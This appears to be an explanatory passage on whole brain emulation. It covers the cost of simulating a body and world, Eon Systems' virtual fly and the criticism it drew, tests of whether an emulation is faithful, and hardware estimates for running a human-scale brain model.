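Experiments of this kind are also hard to interpret. Volunteers know that the experimenters are looking for signs of disturbance, and may feel disturbed partly because they expect to. They also still feel their breathing, their weight and the position of their limbs. A brain model with no body would receive none of these signals, so problems might appear sooner than in any volunteer. But some people with severe paralysis live for years with their minds intact, so loss of movement need not be disastrous for someone who can still see, hear and communicate.

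The 1966 study is reason enough to give a human emulation some kind of body and world from the start, but it is not enough evidence to predict how long the emulation could do without them.

### The cost of a body and a world

The roadmap estimates the computing power needed for a model that runs in real time, measured in teraflops (trillions of arithmetic operations per second). An accelerated brain would need a simulated world that is sped up to match.

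| Part | Estimated cost | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | 518 to 1,037 teraflops | Realistic lighting, 30 images per second |
| Hearing | Up to 16 teraflops | All the sound in a space of 2 × 2 × 2 metres |
| Sounds of colliding objects | 0.0005 teraflops per surface point | Vibration, before any shortcuts |
| Touch | No total | Forces updated about 1,000 times per second |
| Smell | No total | Drifting odours and about 350 active receptor genes |
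| Taste | No total | Few receptor types, but detailed physics of food in the mouth |
| Balance | Negligible | Fluid in the inner ear, and gravity |
| Body with rigid bones | One ordinary workstation | 200 bones and simulated muscles |
| Body with soft tissue | About 100 teraflops | Some 600 muscles that bulge and collide |

Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating a convincing environment would take several hundred teraflops in total, although the estimate for vision alone goes above 1,000. They suspect the vision figure is too high because it assumes the whole view is drawn in fine detail. An eye sees fine detail only near the centre of its view, so the computer could draw the rest more coarsely.

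The figure for soft tissue may be too low. It comes from a model of 30 muscles in the upper limb that took 240 seconds to calculate one frame on a processor running at a few gigaflops (billions of operations per second). A whole body has about 20 times as many muscles. The roadmap gives no frame rate, but at 30 frames per second the body would need

$$240 \times 20 \times 30 = 144{,}000$$

such processors. At one gigaflop each, that is 144 teraflops, and at three it is about 430.

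Simulating a body and a world would add little to the computing power needed for the brain itself. The roadmap's estimate for a spiking network model of the whole human brain is $10^{18}$ operations per second, or a million teraflops, and its estimate for a model with electrophysiology is $10^{22}$. The highest figures for vision, hearing and soft tissue add up to about 1,500 teraflops, or 0.15% of what the spiking network model needs.

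The harder problem is knowing what effect a particular spike should have on a body. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues found that researchers still did not routinely connect brain models to interactive environments. The most ambitious attempts to do so use models of the fly brain.

### Eon's virtual fly

Two simulated fly bodies are in common use, and both run on the physics engine MuJoCo. NeuroMechFly has 87 independent joints, simulated vision and smell, and a shape taken from an X-ray scan of a real fly. The other, flybody, can walk and fly. Its developers trained its controllers with reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a program by trial and error to earn more reward.

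In March 2026 Eon Systems released a video of NeuroMechFly apparently controlled by a fly's brain. The fly follows taste cues towards slices of banana, stops to groom when virtual dust collects on it, then walks on and eats. The brain is mainly the spiking model that Shiu and colleagues published in 2024.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how a brain model and a virtual body exchange signals. Contact with food activates taste neurons, and dust activates touch neurons in the antennae. The brain model calculates its response, the body moves for 15 milliseconds, and the new sensory input goes back to the brain model. The company concedes that updating every 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours.

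The simulated fly's brain controls its body through a few neurons. Two descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body, control steering, and another controls forward speed. Others trigger grooming, and the motor neuron MN9 triggers feeding. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which work in groups.

| Part of the demonstration | Where it came from |
|---|---|
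| Which neurons connect, and with how many synapses | The connectome |
| How each neuron and synapse behaves | The simplified rules of the 2024 brain model |
| Vision | A separate model based on wiring and training, with little effect on behaviour |
| How strongly touch or taste excites sensory neurons | The team's own choice |
| Which descending neurons control which actions | Earlier experiments on real flies |
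| How much those neurons change speed or direction | The team's own choice |
| Leg movements in walking | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |

The connectome therefore helps to determine when the fly turns, grooms or eats, but not how its six legs move, because the map used in this set-up covers the brain and not the nerve cord, where the leg circuits are.

### The dispute over "uploading"

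The company claimed much more in public than in its technical account. Futurism quotes the company's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross calling the fly "a copy of a biological brain" and denying that it was a reinforcement learning policy mimicking biology. According to *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, the chief executive, Michael Andregg, then wrote "We've uploaded a fruit fly". Futurism also repeated the 95% accuracy figure from the 2024 feeding tests, in which the model had no body.

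Even supporters of brain emulation objected. Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* warned of "Science by Press Release" and called for agreed definitions and measures of success.

Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues at the University of Washington responded with an experiment, described in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. They connected a simulation of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body. They then used deep reinforcement learning to train an artificial network between the worm's motor neurons and the fly's leg muscles, and the fly walked. If the network connecting brain to body is trained enough, realistic walking is no evidence that the brain model is right, or even that it comes from the right animal.

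Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus made a similar objection to Eon's fly. He said that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly, and that without the full details nobody could tell whether Eon's model was more accurate than a random one. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggested scrambling the connectome as a control, to see whether the fly behaves the same.

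The sphinx differs somewhat from Eon's method. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning, but Eon Systems describes controllers trained by imitation and links set by hand. Turaga's objection applies to the walking on either account, because the controllers could already make the body walk. It is weaker for feeding and grooming, because tests without a body had already shown that the wiring matters for some of those responses.

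Philip Shiu, who leads engineering at Eon, partly agreed with the critics. He told The Transmitter that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name. Eon's technical post also says the results do not prove that structure alone can reproduce all of a fly's behaviour.

### Scrambling the wiring

In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) ran the control Cowley suggested, though on a different model. He used two newer connectomes that include the nerve cord, one from a female fly and one from a male, each with about 160,000 neurons. He connected them to simulated bodies and compared the real wiring with several kinds of scrambled wiring.

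Sugar on the mouthparts made the proboscis extend in all five runs with each connectome. Scrambling connections across the whole nervous system stopped the motor neuron MN9 from firing, but swapping partners only within the same type of neuron did not. Feeding therefore depends on which types of neuron connect, but not on the exact partners within each type. An emulation of one individual would need the exact partners too, because a memory may well depend on them.

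The wiring also produced a reflex that resists a push on a leg joint. Muñoz Arias replaced the fly's muscles with simulated motors, springs and artificial muscles. The reflex persisted in all 20 versions of the male's body and 19 of the female's, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to give an emulation a robot body.

But neither fly could stand or walk by itself. Their bodies stayed 0.75 to 0.86 millimetres high, the height of a limp fly, while standing would have raised them to at least 1.1. They couldn't fly stably either. To produce walking, Muñoz Arias had to add an engineered controller that took commands from three types of descending neuron. With that controller, the male walked at 14 millimetres per second using the simplest motor but only 5 using artificial muscles.

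He also rebuilt another group's virtual fly, which had seemed to need the real connectome to find its way to an odour. He found that the navigation came from a rule the programmers had written, and that the network supplied only one number to that rule.

This is a single-author preprint, and not all of the model's failures are evidence against connectomes. The model gives every neuron the same simple properties, as the 2024 model did. Its leg circuits almost never produced a rhythm when Muñoz Arias simulated spikes, but often did when the simulation used average firing rates instead. Better neuron models might therefore recover some of the missing coordination.

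### From flies to people

Public interest in virtual flies grew again in September 2026, when people online connected the male fly's connectome to video games and robots. Mineault (2026) found in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that most of the demonstrations whose code he could locate did not complete the loop from sensation to action. For example, the fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had trained on one song, could not play others, and made little use of what it saw.

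An emulated person whose walking was controlled by engineered software could still do research, so the speed-up argument does not depend on reproducing a person's gait. But such software makes it harder to judge from the body's behaviour how well the brain has been emulated. A human body model with built-in speech would be especially misleading, because most people would take fluent conversation as a sign that the emulation had worked.

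Eon plans to emulate a mouse next, and Futurism quotes Wissner-Gross saying that the question is now "one of scale, not of kind". The fly emulation gives little support for this, because its brain model has no plasticity, hunger or hormones. It cannot learn where the food was or lose interest after a meal. These omissions matter more in mammals. As Mineault points out, fly brains are much alike and their wiring drives much of a fly's behavior, whereas a lot of the function of mammalian cortex comes from learning. An emulation of a particular mouse or person would have to capture what that individual had learned.

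## How could anyone tell that an emulation is faithful?

Even an excellent emulation would soon behave differently from the original brain when given the same input, because neural circuits can be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences between two copies keep growing. It would therefore fail the obvious test of faithfulness, which is to check whether the two do the same thing.

### Why exact prediction is the wrong standard

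Suppose a neuron's voltage in the emulation starts out wrong by a millionth of a millivolt, and the difference from the original doubles every 50 milliseconds. (The interval is made up, but any fixed doubling time gives the same pattern.) After $t$ milliseconds the difference is

$$d(t) = 10^{-6} \times 2^{t/50} \text{ mV}.$$

| Time | Doublings | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 | 0.000001 mV |
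| 0.25 s | 5 | 0.00003 mV |
| 0.5 s | 10 | 0.001 mV |
| 0.75 s | 15 | 0.03 mV |
| 1 s | 20 | 1 mV |

A difference of one millivolt can decide whether a neuron near its threshold fires, so after about a second the two copies start to produce different spikes. Measuring the starting voltage a thousand times more accurately would delay this by only half a second, the time the difference takes to double ten times.

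Even two runs of the original brain from the same starting state would diverge. If the brain's own noise shifts the voltage by 0.03 millivolts, the runs will be a millivolt apart after a quarter of a second. This is why Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, which compares a model's error with the brain's own noise. An error of 0.001 millivolts would meet that standard here, even though the emulation and the brain would soon be doing different things.

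To apply this standard, researchers have to compare many trials. Suppose a neuron's response to a flash of light varies around its average with variance $\sigma^2$. The mean squared difference between two trials of the same brain is then $2\sigma^2$. If the emulation varies just as much but its average response is wrong by $b$, the mean squared difference between its trials and the brain's is

$$2\sigma^2 + b^2.$$

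When $b$ is half of $\sigma$, the error is only 12.5% larger than for a perfect emulation, so detecting the difference would take many trials. A model that gave the brain's average response every time would have an error of $\sigma^2$, half that of a perfect emulation. Ranking models by error alone can therefore put a model with no variability above a faithful one.

### The minimal brain emulation

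Zanichelli and colleagues propose a standard, "minimal brain emulation", for deciding whether a model counts as an emulation, not for measuring how accurate it is. The standard sets a minimum for five of the seven properties on which they grade models.

| Property | Not enough | Minimum | More than the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Connections drawn from statistical rules | An accurate map of the synapses | – |
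| Coverage | One or several brain areas | Nearly the whole brain | Nearly the whole body |
| Cell types | One type for every neuron | A diversity of types | Non-neuronal cells as well |
| Neurons | Units that do not spike | Simple spiking units | Neurons with several compartments |
| Timing | Steps of hundreds of milliseconds | The timescale of spikes | Microseconds or faster |
| Plasticity | – | None required | Growth and loss of connections |
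| Neuromodulation | – | None required | Several interacting systems with feedback |

Some of the criteria are unclear. The full report counts a model as "whole brain" if it includes 90% of the neurons, but the survey's website requires 95% of the neurons and 95% of the brain's volume. The fly model by Shiu and colleagues has 127,400 of about 140,000 neurons, or 91%, so it meets only the first threshold. Its neurons may also not be diverse enough to qualify, since they differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons.

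Zanichelli and colleagues use separate scales to grade what a model does, including how complex its behaviour is, how well it copes with new situations, and whether it can learn over seconds, days or years. They say the field has no standard way to measure faithfulness, and that predicting neural activity is not a sufficient test.

### Predicting a fish's brain activity

Most tests so far have nevertheless measured how well a model predicts recorded activity. The largest public test is the Zebrafish Activity Prediction Benchmark, which Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) introduced in *ZAPBench*. They immobilised a six-day-old zebrafish and recorded calcium signals from 71,721 of its neurons for two hours while showing it nine kinds of visual display. A model receives either about four seconds or about four minutes of activity and predicts the next 32 time steps, roughly 30 seconds. Its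 score is the average absolute error across all neurons.

The benchmark includes two simple baselines. One predicts that each neuron will stay at its recent average, and the other predicts the neuron's average response to the same point in the same display. Most models beat both on average, but the margin was small in some settings. With four seconds of history, only 53 of 120 model runs beat the display-based average at the last time step. With four minutes, four of the five types of model were about equally accurate, including one that predicts each neuron from its own past and ignores the other neurons.

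The model that predicts best from a short history of brain activity works directly on the three-dimensional video of the brain. In *Forecasting Whole-Brain Neuronal Activity from Volumetric Video*, Immer, Lueckmann and colleagues (2025) report that its error when predicting one time step ahead was about 8% lower than that of the best model using separate neuron signals. When they randomly swapped the signals between neurons, the video model's predictions got worse, so it was using some information about how neurons relate to their neighbours. Training it first on recordings from up to eight other fish did not help, but adding 14% more data from the same fish did. They suspect that the recordings differed in signal and noise, so this is only weak evidence that the fish's brains worked differently.

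Later models have mostly reduced the computing needed for good predictions. *Aster* (2026) describes an AI system that wrote a model matching the video model's one-step error of 0.0182, on signals that range from −0.25 to 1.5, with 190 times less computing. *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) reports a one-step error below 0.02, but its model predicts spike probabilities in other recordings, so the two errors are not comparable.

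Passing this kind of test shows that a model has found regularities in the brain's activity under familiar conditions, but not that it works like the brain. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that gives every neuron realistic ion channels but no connections to other neurons. The model was about as accurate as several standard forecasting methods on ZAPBench, though less accurate than the video model. Real neurons influence each other, so a model can do well on this benchmark with one of the most important parts of the brain missing.

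The recordings also contain only about one image per second, so a model could get every individual spike wrong without affecting its score. Nobody knows how low the error could go, because brains are noisy enough that even a perfect forecaster would make mistakes, and the experiment did not repeat each display often enough to measure that noise. Lueckmann and colleagues suggest also measuring whether a model's activity has realistic statistics, which would help catch models that only predict averages.

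### Disturbing the brain and the model

Researchers can learn more by changing something and checking whether the model responds as the brain does. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, showed why this matters with a simulated zebrafish whose circuit they knew completely. The fish has a body, cameras for eyes, and a visual circuit that steers its swimming. They recorded 36 units of the circuit while the fish watched moving stripes, then had an AI system write and improve programs to predict the activity.

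The best program was almost ten times as accurate as standard forecasting methods on the three patterns of motion it had trained on, but its accuracy fell sharply on a fourth. In the true circuit, an early group of visual neurons drives a later group. The program mostly missed these connections and instead used a memory loop inside the later group that the true circuit does not have. When the researchers set all the activity to a high level and let it settle, the program produced oscillations that the true circuit did not.

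They then repeated the search with a list of which connections exist, but not their strengths or whether they excite or inhibit. The best program from this search did much better on the fourth pattern. It also recovered the signs and relative strengths of the connections, with less than a thirtieth of the first program's error.

This is good news for emulation, since a connectome supplies a similar list. But it is unclear how well the method would work on a real brain. The simulated circuit is tiny, and the researchers could observe all of it without noise. Their hints also described how the circuit was organised and what its inputs did.

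The same study found that a correct model can fail a prediction test. When the researchers gave the true circuit no visual input, its activity died away and it predicted less accurately than repeating the recent average would have. A real fish also smells, hears and feels things that nobody records, so a faithful model of its brain could score lower than a less faithful one because it lacks those inputs.

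Passing a wide range of perturbation tests would be strong evidence that a model reproduces the causes of brain activity as well as the activity itself. A wrong model could pass tests that were too narrow. The fly feeding screen, for example, activated 106 types of neuron but checked only one motor neuron, so mistakes in most of the brain would not have affected the score. Short experiments also cannot show whether the model would learn correctly over the following weeks.

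### Behaviour and memory

Putting the model in a body tests whether it still works when its own actions change what it senses. To find food in an unfamiliar maze, an emulated mouse would have to turn sensation into movement over many cycles without its errors building up. As with the virtual flies, software in the body could produce much of the behavior, so researchers should settle the body's design in advance and repeat the test with the model's wiring scrambled. Even then, success might show only that the model behaves like a typical mouse.

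A trained memory would test whether the emulation had kept something specific to one animal. Flies can learn to avoid an odour that they have experienced together with an electric shock. Researchers could train some flies to avoid odour A and others to avoid odour B, then preserve and map their brains. The modellers would not know which fly had learned what. If ten emulations all avoided the correct odour, the chance of this happening by luck would be

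$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1024}.$$

Choosing the correct odour would be impressive, because a generic fly model could only guess. It would show that preservation and scanning had kept the memory and that the model could use it, but not that everything else was right. The training might enlarge a few synapses so clearly that even a crude model would choose correctly. A harder test would use several memories formed at different times, then check whether the emulation could learn something new and forget it at a normal rate.

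### Recognising the individual

An emulation of an individual has to resemble its original more than it resembles any other brain. Researchers could test this by recording five fish, emulating all of them, and asking someone who did not know the answers to match each emulation to its fish. Random matching would have a 1 in 120 chance of getting all five right.

However, the criterion is comparative, so a badly damaged emulation could pass. Someone with a severe brain injury may still resemble their former self more than they resemble a stranger.

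For emulations of people, the roadmap mentions a personalised Turing test, in which those who know a person well try to tell that person's answers from the emulation's. Passing would show that the emulation had kept much of what others know about the person. It would be much weaker evidence about private memories or how the answers arise, and a language model trained on the person's diary and messages might also pass. Friends could ask about events that were never written down, but only ones they remember themselves. A faithful emulation might fail because it was frightened, had lost its memory of the person's last days, or found its new body hard to use.

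### When the original is dead

Scanning destroys the brain, so nobody can run new experiments on the original, and without recordings from the person's lifetime there is no brain activity to compare with the emulation's. The University of Warwick's *how close are we to a digital twin human brain* describes a proposed scale on which a brain model's fidelity depends partly on how complete its measurements are and whether they can be updated, which is impossible once the donor is dead.

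Donors could help by taking tests beforehand. Suppose a person's score for impulsiveness varies from one sitting to the next with a standard deviation of $s$. If the donor and the emulation each took the test once, their scores would have to differ by about

$$1.96\sqrt{2}\,s \approx 2.8s$$

before chance became an unlikely explanation. Researchers could reset the emulation and test it hundreds of times, but this would lower the threshold only to about $2s$, because the donor's single score would still be uncertain. If the donor had taken the test 16 times, the threshold would fall to about $0.5s$. That is a good reason to collect repeated measurements early, although practice may change the scores.

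Tests also detect only the changes that someone thought to look for. An emulation might have normal memory and reasoning but be slightly less patient than the original person, or care a little less about its children. Asking it whether it has changed may not help, since the damage could affect its judgement of itself. Comparing it with other emulations would not help either if the scanning process had damaged them all in the same way.

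Some errors would take months to appear. If a mistake in the plasticity rule weakened certain synapses by 0.1% a day, they would lose only 0.7% of their strength in a week but 31% in a year. The daily error could be much smaller than the brain's noise, so an emulation could pass every test in its first week and still become confused or depressed later. Long animal trials would catch some of these problems, but probably not those that affect language or a sense of self.

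### Test runs that may suffer

In *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014), Sandberg notes that a failed test run may hurt an emulated animal if it can feel pain, and that researchers may not recognise its distress. He proposes that they assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. An emulated mouse would then get at least the protection a laboratory mouse gets, even if no one has settled whether it is conscious.

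Some of Sandberg's precautions are easier to apply in software than in living animals. Researchers could block the output of the pain system, which would work like a perfect painkiller. They could run only part of a brain, or run all of it too briefly for any experience to occur. He warns that this relies on knowing which parts of the brain produce suffering, and that some experiments need a whole, behaving animal.

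These precautions conflict with the most informative tests. A brain without a working pain system is not a faithful copy, and a run of a few milliseconds cannot reveal a slow change in personality. Resetting an emulation to repeat a test hundreds of times might also cause hundreds of unpleasant experiences. Researchers could reduce the harm by doing as much of the testing as possible with small circuits and simple animals, and by agreeing in advance on signs of distress that would end a run. If a human emulation turned out to be damaged, they could save its state and pause it until they knew how to repair it, but they would have to decide whether it was well enough to be consulted.

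## How much computing would one human brain take?

The size of the computer needed to run a human emulation depends mostly on how much detail the model contains. The evidence so far suggests that the necessary detail lies between levels 4 and 6 of the roadmap's ladder. The roadmap's estimates of the necessary speed differ by a factor of ten million across those three levels.

### Operations and memory

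To estimate the speed needed for real time, Sandberg and Bostrom multiply three numbers:

$$\text{operations per second} = \text{items} \times \text{operations per update} \times \text{updates per second}.$$

At level 4 the items are synapses, which outnumber neurons by about 10,000 to one. At level 5 they are compartments, the small segments that a model divides each neuron into. Level 6 uses ten times as many compartments and tracks about 100 chemical concentrations in each.

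| Level | Items | Operations per update | Updates per second | Operations per second, as printed | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $10^{15}$ synapses | 10 | $10^3$ | $10^{18}$ | 8,000 terabytes |
| 5 | $10^{15}$ compartments | $10^3$ | $10^4$ | $10^{22}$ | 10,000 terabytes |
| 6 | $10^{18}$ concentrations | $10^3$ | $10^4$ | $10^{25}$ | 1,000,000 terabytes |

A level 4 model stores eight bytes for each synapse, four to identify the neuron it connects to and four for its state. Level 5 needs ten one-byte variables per compartment, and level 6 needs one byte for each concentration.

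Some of these figures need correcting. The level 4 numbers multiply to $10^{19}$, although $10^{18}$ would be right for a brain with $10^{14}$ synapses, another common estimate. At level 5, Sandberg and Bostrom assume 1,000 operations per millisecond but count them every tenth of a millisecond. Counting them once per millisecond would give $10^{21}$. They were not aiming for this precision, and they note that a factor of ten shifts their forecasts by only about five years.

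The level 6 estimate is probably too high for a different reason. It assumes the computer updates every concentration 10,000 times a second, but many of these chemicals change over seconds. Updating them ten times a second would reduce the total to $10^{22}$, the same as the printed figure for level 5. The memory requirement would stay the same because the computer would still have to hold all $10^{18}$ values.

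An appendix to the roadmap gives a far larger memory figure for a compartment model, $1.12 \times 10^{28}$ bits, which Zanichelli and colleagues repeat as the top of the roadmap's range. That figure is an arithmetic mistake. The estimate assumes $10^{11}$ neurons with $10^4$ compartments each and 14 bytes per compartment, which comes to $1.12 \times 10^{17}$ bits, or 14,000 terabytes.

The number of compartments matters more than most of these slips. Zanichelli and colleagues also consider a model with only five compartments per neuron, which they think could probably capture how dendrites combine signals. At 1,200 operations per millisecond for each compartment, the usual figure for the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, the neurons would need

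$$8.6 \times 10^{10} \times 5 \times 1{,}200 \times 1{,}000 \approx 5 \times 10^{17}$$

operations per second, about 20,000 times fewer than the printed level 5 estimate. The synapses would add to this. The model also leaves out glia, neuromodulators and long-term plasticity, so it could not form new memories.

### Matching the brain without copying it

Matching the brain's abilities without copying how it works might take much less computing. In his 2020 report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith judged that $10^{15}$ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does. He thought it unlikely that this would take more than $10^{21}$. Both judgements assume the right software, which he warned might be very hard to create.

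One of his methods counts the spikes that arrive at synapses. If $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses each receive 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, there are $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ arrivals per second. At 1 to 100 operations per arrival, the total is $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ operations per second. The level 4 estimate is higher mainly because a level 4 emulation updates every synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived.

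Another method compares the brain with programs that do similar things. Sandberg and Bostrom describe how the roboticist Hans Moravec worked out how many instructions a computer needs to process images as the retina does, then scaled this up to the whole brain. He arrived at about $10^{14}$ instructions per second. A program that detects edges in an image can use whatever method is fastest, without simulating ion channels. But an emulation has to reproduce the brain's internal dynamics and store whatever that particular brain has learned. An estimate made this way is therefore a poor guide to how much computing an emulation needs, though it suggests that other programs could match the brain's abilities with less.

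### The forecasts and the machines of 2026

Sandberg and Bostrom forecast when a million dollars would buy enough speed for each level. They give one set of dates based on the trend in supercomputers and another based on the slower trend in ordinary computers. For comparison, LineShine, a current supercomputer in Shenzhen, has 22,680 nodes, or separate computers, with a combined peak of about $2.7 \times 10^{18}$ operations per second. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used it to simulate a network with as many neurons as a human brain.

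| Level | Supercomputer trend | Ordinary computer trend | Machines like LineShine needed, at peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2019 | 2042 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 2033 | 2068 | 3,700 |
| 6 | 2044 | 2087 | 3.7 million |

Supercomputers are now fast enough for level 4, but they cost far more than a million dollars. The American machine El Capitan performs $1.74 \times 10^{18}$ operations per second, and Zanichelli and colleagues give 600 million dollars as a typical price for a leading supercomputer. At that price, a million dollars buys about 1/350 of the speed that level 4 requires.

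The supercomputer forecast went wrong partly because of its starting point, Roadrunner, which reached $10^{15}$ operations per second in 2008. The forecast adds about 3.7 years for every further factor of ten. Sandberg and Bostrom put Roadrunner's cost at about 100 million dollars, so the dates apply to machines of that price, and even for those, 2019 was too early. The forecast based on ordinary computers has done better. Its formula gives 1.1 billion operations per second per dollar for 2024, and El Capitan delivers about 2.9 billion.

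Chips built for machine learning run much faster with less precise numbers. Zanichelli and colleagues put the theoretical peak of xAI's Colossus cluster, with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, at over $10^{20}$ operations per second with 16-bit numbers. That is a hundred times the printed level 4 estimate but a hundredth of the level 5 estimate. It is unclear whether 16 bits would be precise enough for a long simulation.

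### Storing and reading the synapses

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom expected processing speed to be a bigger problem than storage, though they knew that data might not reach the processors fast enough. Zanichelli and colleagues now consider memory capacity and the links between processors the main hardware limits for mammalian brains. El Capitan, for example, is fast enough for the printed level 4 estimate, but its 5,400 terabytes of fast memory could hold only about two-thirds of the synapses.

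At eight bytes each, $10^{15}$ synapses take up $8 \times 10^{15}$ bytes. An H100 is an accelerator, a chip that performs many calculations at once, and it has 80 gigabytes of fast memory. The synapses would therefore fill

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{15}}{80 \times 10^9} = 100{,}000$$

such chips. Reading them is a separate problem. An H100's memory can supply about 3.35 terabytes per second, a rate known as its bandwidth. If the program reads each synapse once a second, it needs the combined bandwidth of about 2,400 chips. If it reads every synapse every millisecond, it needs that of 2.4 million.

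LineShine's newer processor, the LX2, has slightly faster memory but less of it.

| | H100 | LX2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast memory | 80 gigabytes | 32 gigabytes |
| Bandwidth | 3.35 terabytes per second | About 4 terabytes per second |
| Chips needed to hold $10^{15}$ synapses | 100,000 | 250,000 |
| Chips needed to read each synapse once a second | 2,400 | 2,000 |
| Chips needed to read each synapse every millisecond | 2.4 million | 2 million |
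| Time to read a chip's whole memory | 24 milliseconds | 8 milliseconds |

Each LX2 also has 256 gigabytes of slower memory. Using both kinds, about 28,000 processors could hold all the synapses, and LineShine has 45,360. Its fast memory alone could hold only 18% of them. (For a brain with $10^{14}$ synapses, all the chip counts would be ten times smaller.)

The figure in the last row limits how fast a machine with full memory can run. An H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read its full memory, so a model that updated every synapse each millisecond of simulated time would run at least 24 times slower than real time. Engineers could spread the synapses over 24 times as many chips, but most of the memory would then be empty and the chips would have to exchange more messages.

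A program can avoid most of this reading if it handles a synapse only when a spike arrives there. Sandberg and Bostrom give the cost of simulating one second of brain activity this way as

$$c_U \frac{N}{\Delta t} + c_P\, F N p,$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons, $\Delta t$ is the length of a time step in seconds, $F$ is the average number of spikes per second, and $p$ is the number of synapses per neuron. Updating one neuron costs $c_U$, and delivering a spike to one synapse costs $c_P$. With $10^{11}$ neurons, 10,000 synapses each, one spike per second and steps of a tenth of a millisecond, there are $10^{15}$ neuron updates and $10^{15}$ deliveries. The program then reads each synapse only once a second on average.

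This works well for simple synapses, because when a spike arrives, the program can calculate how far the synapse has recovered since the last spike. It works less well if the synapse keeps exchanging chemicals with its surroundings, as the experiments on glia suggest some do.

Even then, the active synapses are scattered across memory, and the processor does very little arithmetic with each one. Feng and colleagues' simulation sustained $2.4 \times 10^{16}$ operations per second, about 1% of the peak speed of the nodes it used. Faster processors alone would not help much. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, compared with 1.6-fold for memory bandwidth and 1.4-fold for bandwidth between chips. Over ten years, those rates compound to about 240-fold, 10-fold and 5-fold.

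### Sending spikes between chips

A neuron may connect to thousands of others across many chips, so each spike becomes many tiny messages that have to arrive on time. The interconnect, the links that carry data between processors, works best with fewer, larger messages.

Feng and colleagues measured this traffic in their human-scale model, which they divided among about 295,000 processes, or copies of the program running in parallel. On average, each process sent spikes to about 19,000 others, in messages of 357 bytes. Network links usually need packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes to approach full speed, so messages this small would use only about 4% of a link's capacity. Each message takes about a microsecond to travel a single hop. Sending 19,000 messages one at a time would take about 20 milliseconds, but a real-time simulation with one-millisecond steps has only one millisecond for each step.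 In practice, a process sends many messages at once.

Their solution relies on the time real spikes take to travel. A spike in the model reaches its targets after about 76 time steps on average, so the computer has time to bundle it with others going the same way. It can also send spikes early, while the processors are busy with other work, and hold them until they are due. This improved the simulation's overall performance by 59 to 262% compared with standard communication software.

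Gap junctions act almost instantly, so they leave no such slack. Sandberg and Bostrom also warn that performance will be worse if processors have to exchange more than the time and place of each spike. Processors would have to do so wherever diffusing chemicals or electrical fields crossed from one processor's piece of brain to the next.

### The largest simulations

Some simulations already have as many neurons as a human brain.

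| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Source of the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | 1,000 trillion | 27 processors | Generated by the program when needed |
| Fudan University | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics processors | Scans of one person, plus statistics |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes of Fugaku | Mostly statistics |
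| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes of LineShine | Scans, plus statistics |

Eugene Izhikevich's run took 50 days to simulate one second, about 4.3 million times slower than real time. His small cluster could not store $10^{15}$ synapses, so the program regenerated each connection whenever a spike used it. An emulation could not do this, because nobody can regenerate a particular person's synapses from a formula.

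*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes the Fudan model, which ran much faster. One second of activity took 65 seconds to compute when neurons fired about 7 times a second on average, and 119 seconds when they fired about 30 times a second. The researchers scanned a member of their team and divided the image of his brain into about 24,000 small volumes. The amount of grey matter in each volume determined how many simulated neurons it received. Diffusion imaging, which tracks water moving along bundles of fibres, gave the probability of a connection between any two volumes.

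Fewer than 1% of pairs of volumes had a connection, which leaves about 4 million measured values for 47.8 trillion synapses, or one for every 12 million. Diffusion imaging also cannot show which way a connection runs. The program drew individual connections at random and their strengths from distributions that the researchers had fitted to scans of blood oxygen. The model has no learning and no delays between neurons.

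After fitting, the model's resting blood-oxygen signals had an average correlation of 0.93 with the real ones. During a visual task, for which the researchers fitted only the brain area receiving the images, the average was 0.53. Networks of different sizes with the same broad structure gave very similar signals, so even a close match is little evidence about individual neurons. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that limited bandwidth restricted the model to an average of at most 1,000 synapses per neuron, while a human neuron can have 10,000.

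CerebroSim has about twice as many synapses as the Fudan model and does include delays. Feng and colleagues also used brain scans to place neurons and connect regions, then drew synapse strengths and delays at random. They left out plasticity because there is too little evidence to set its parameters across a whole brain. The main part of the run took about 2,900 seconds, but they do not report how much brain time this covered, so readers cannot calculate the slowdown.

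Their software can also regenerate synapses instead of storing them, as Izhikevich's did. In a test on 144 nodes, regenerating synapses and using a more compact index reduced memory use to 22% of the original. But regeneration works only if the synapses are random and never change. An emulation that learned would have to store all its synapses, so it would need far more memory than a random network of the same size.

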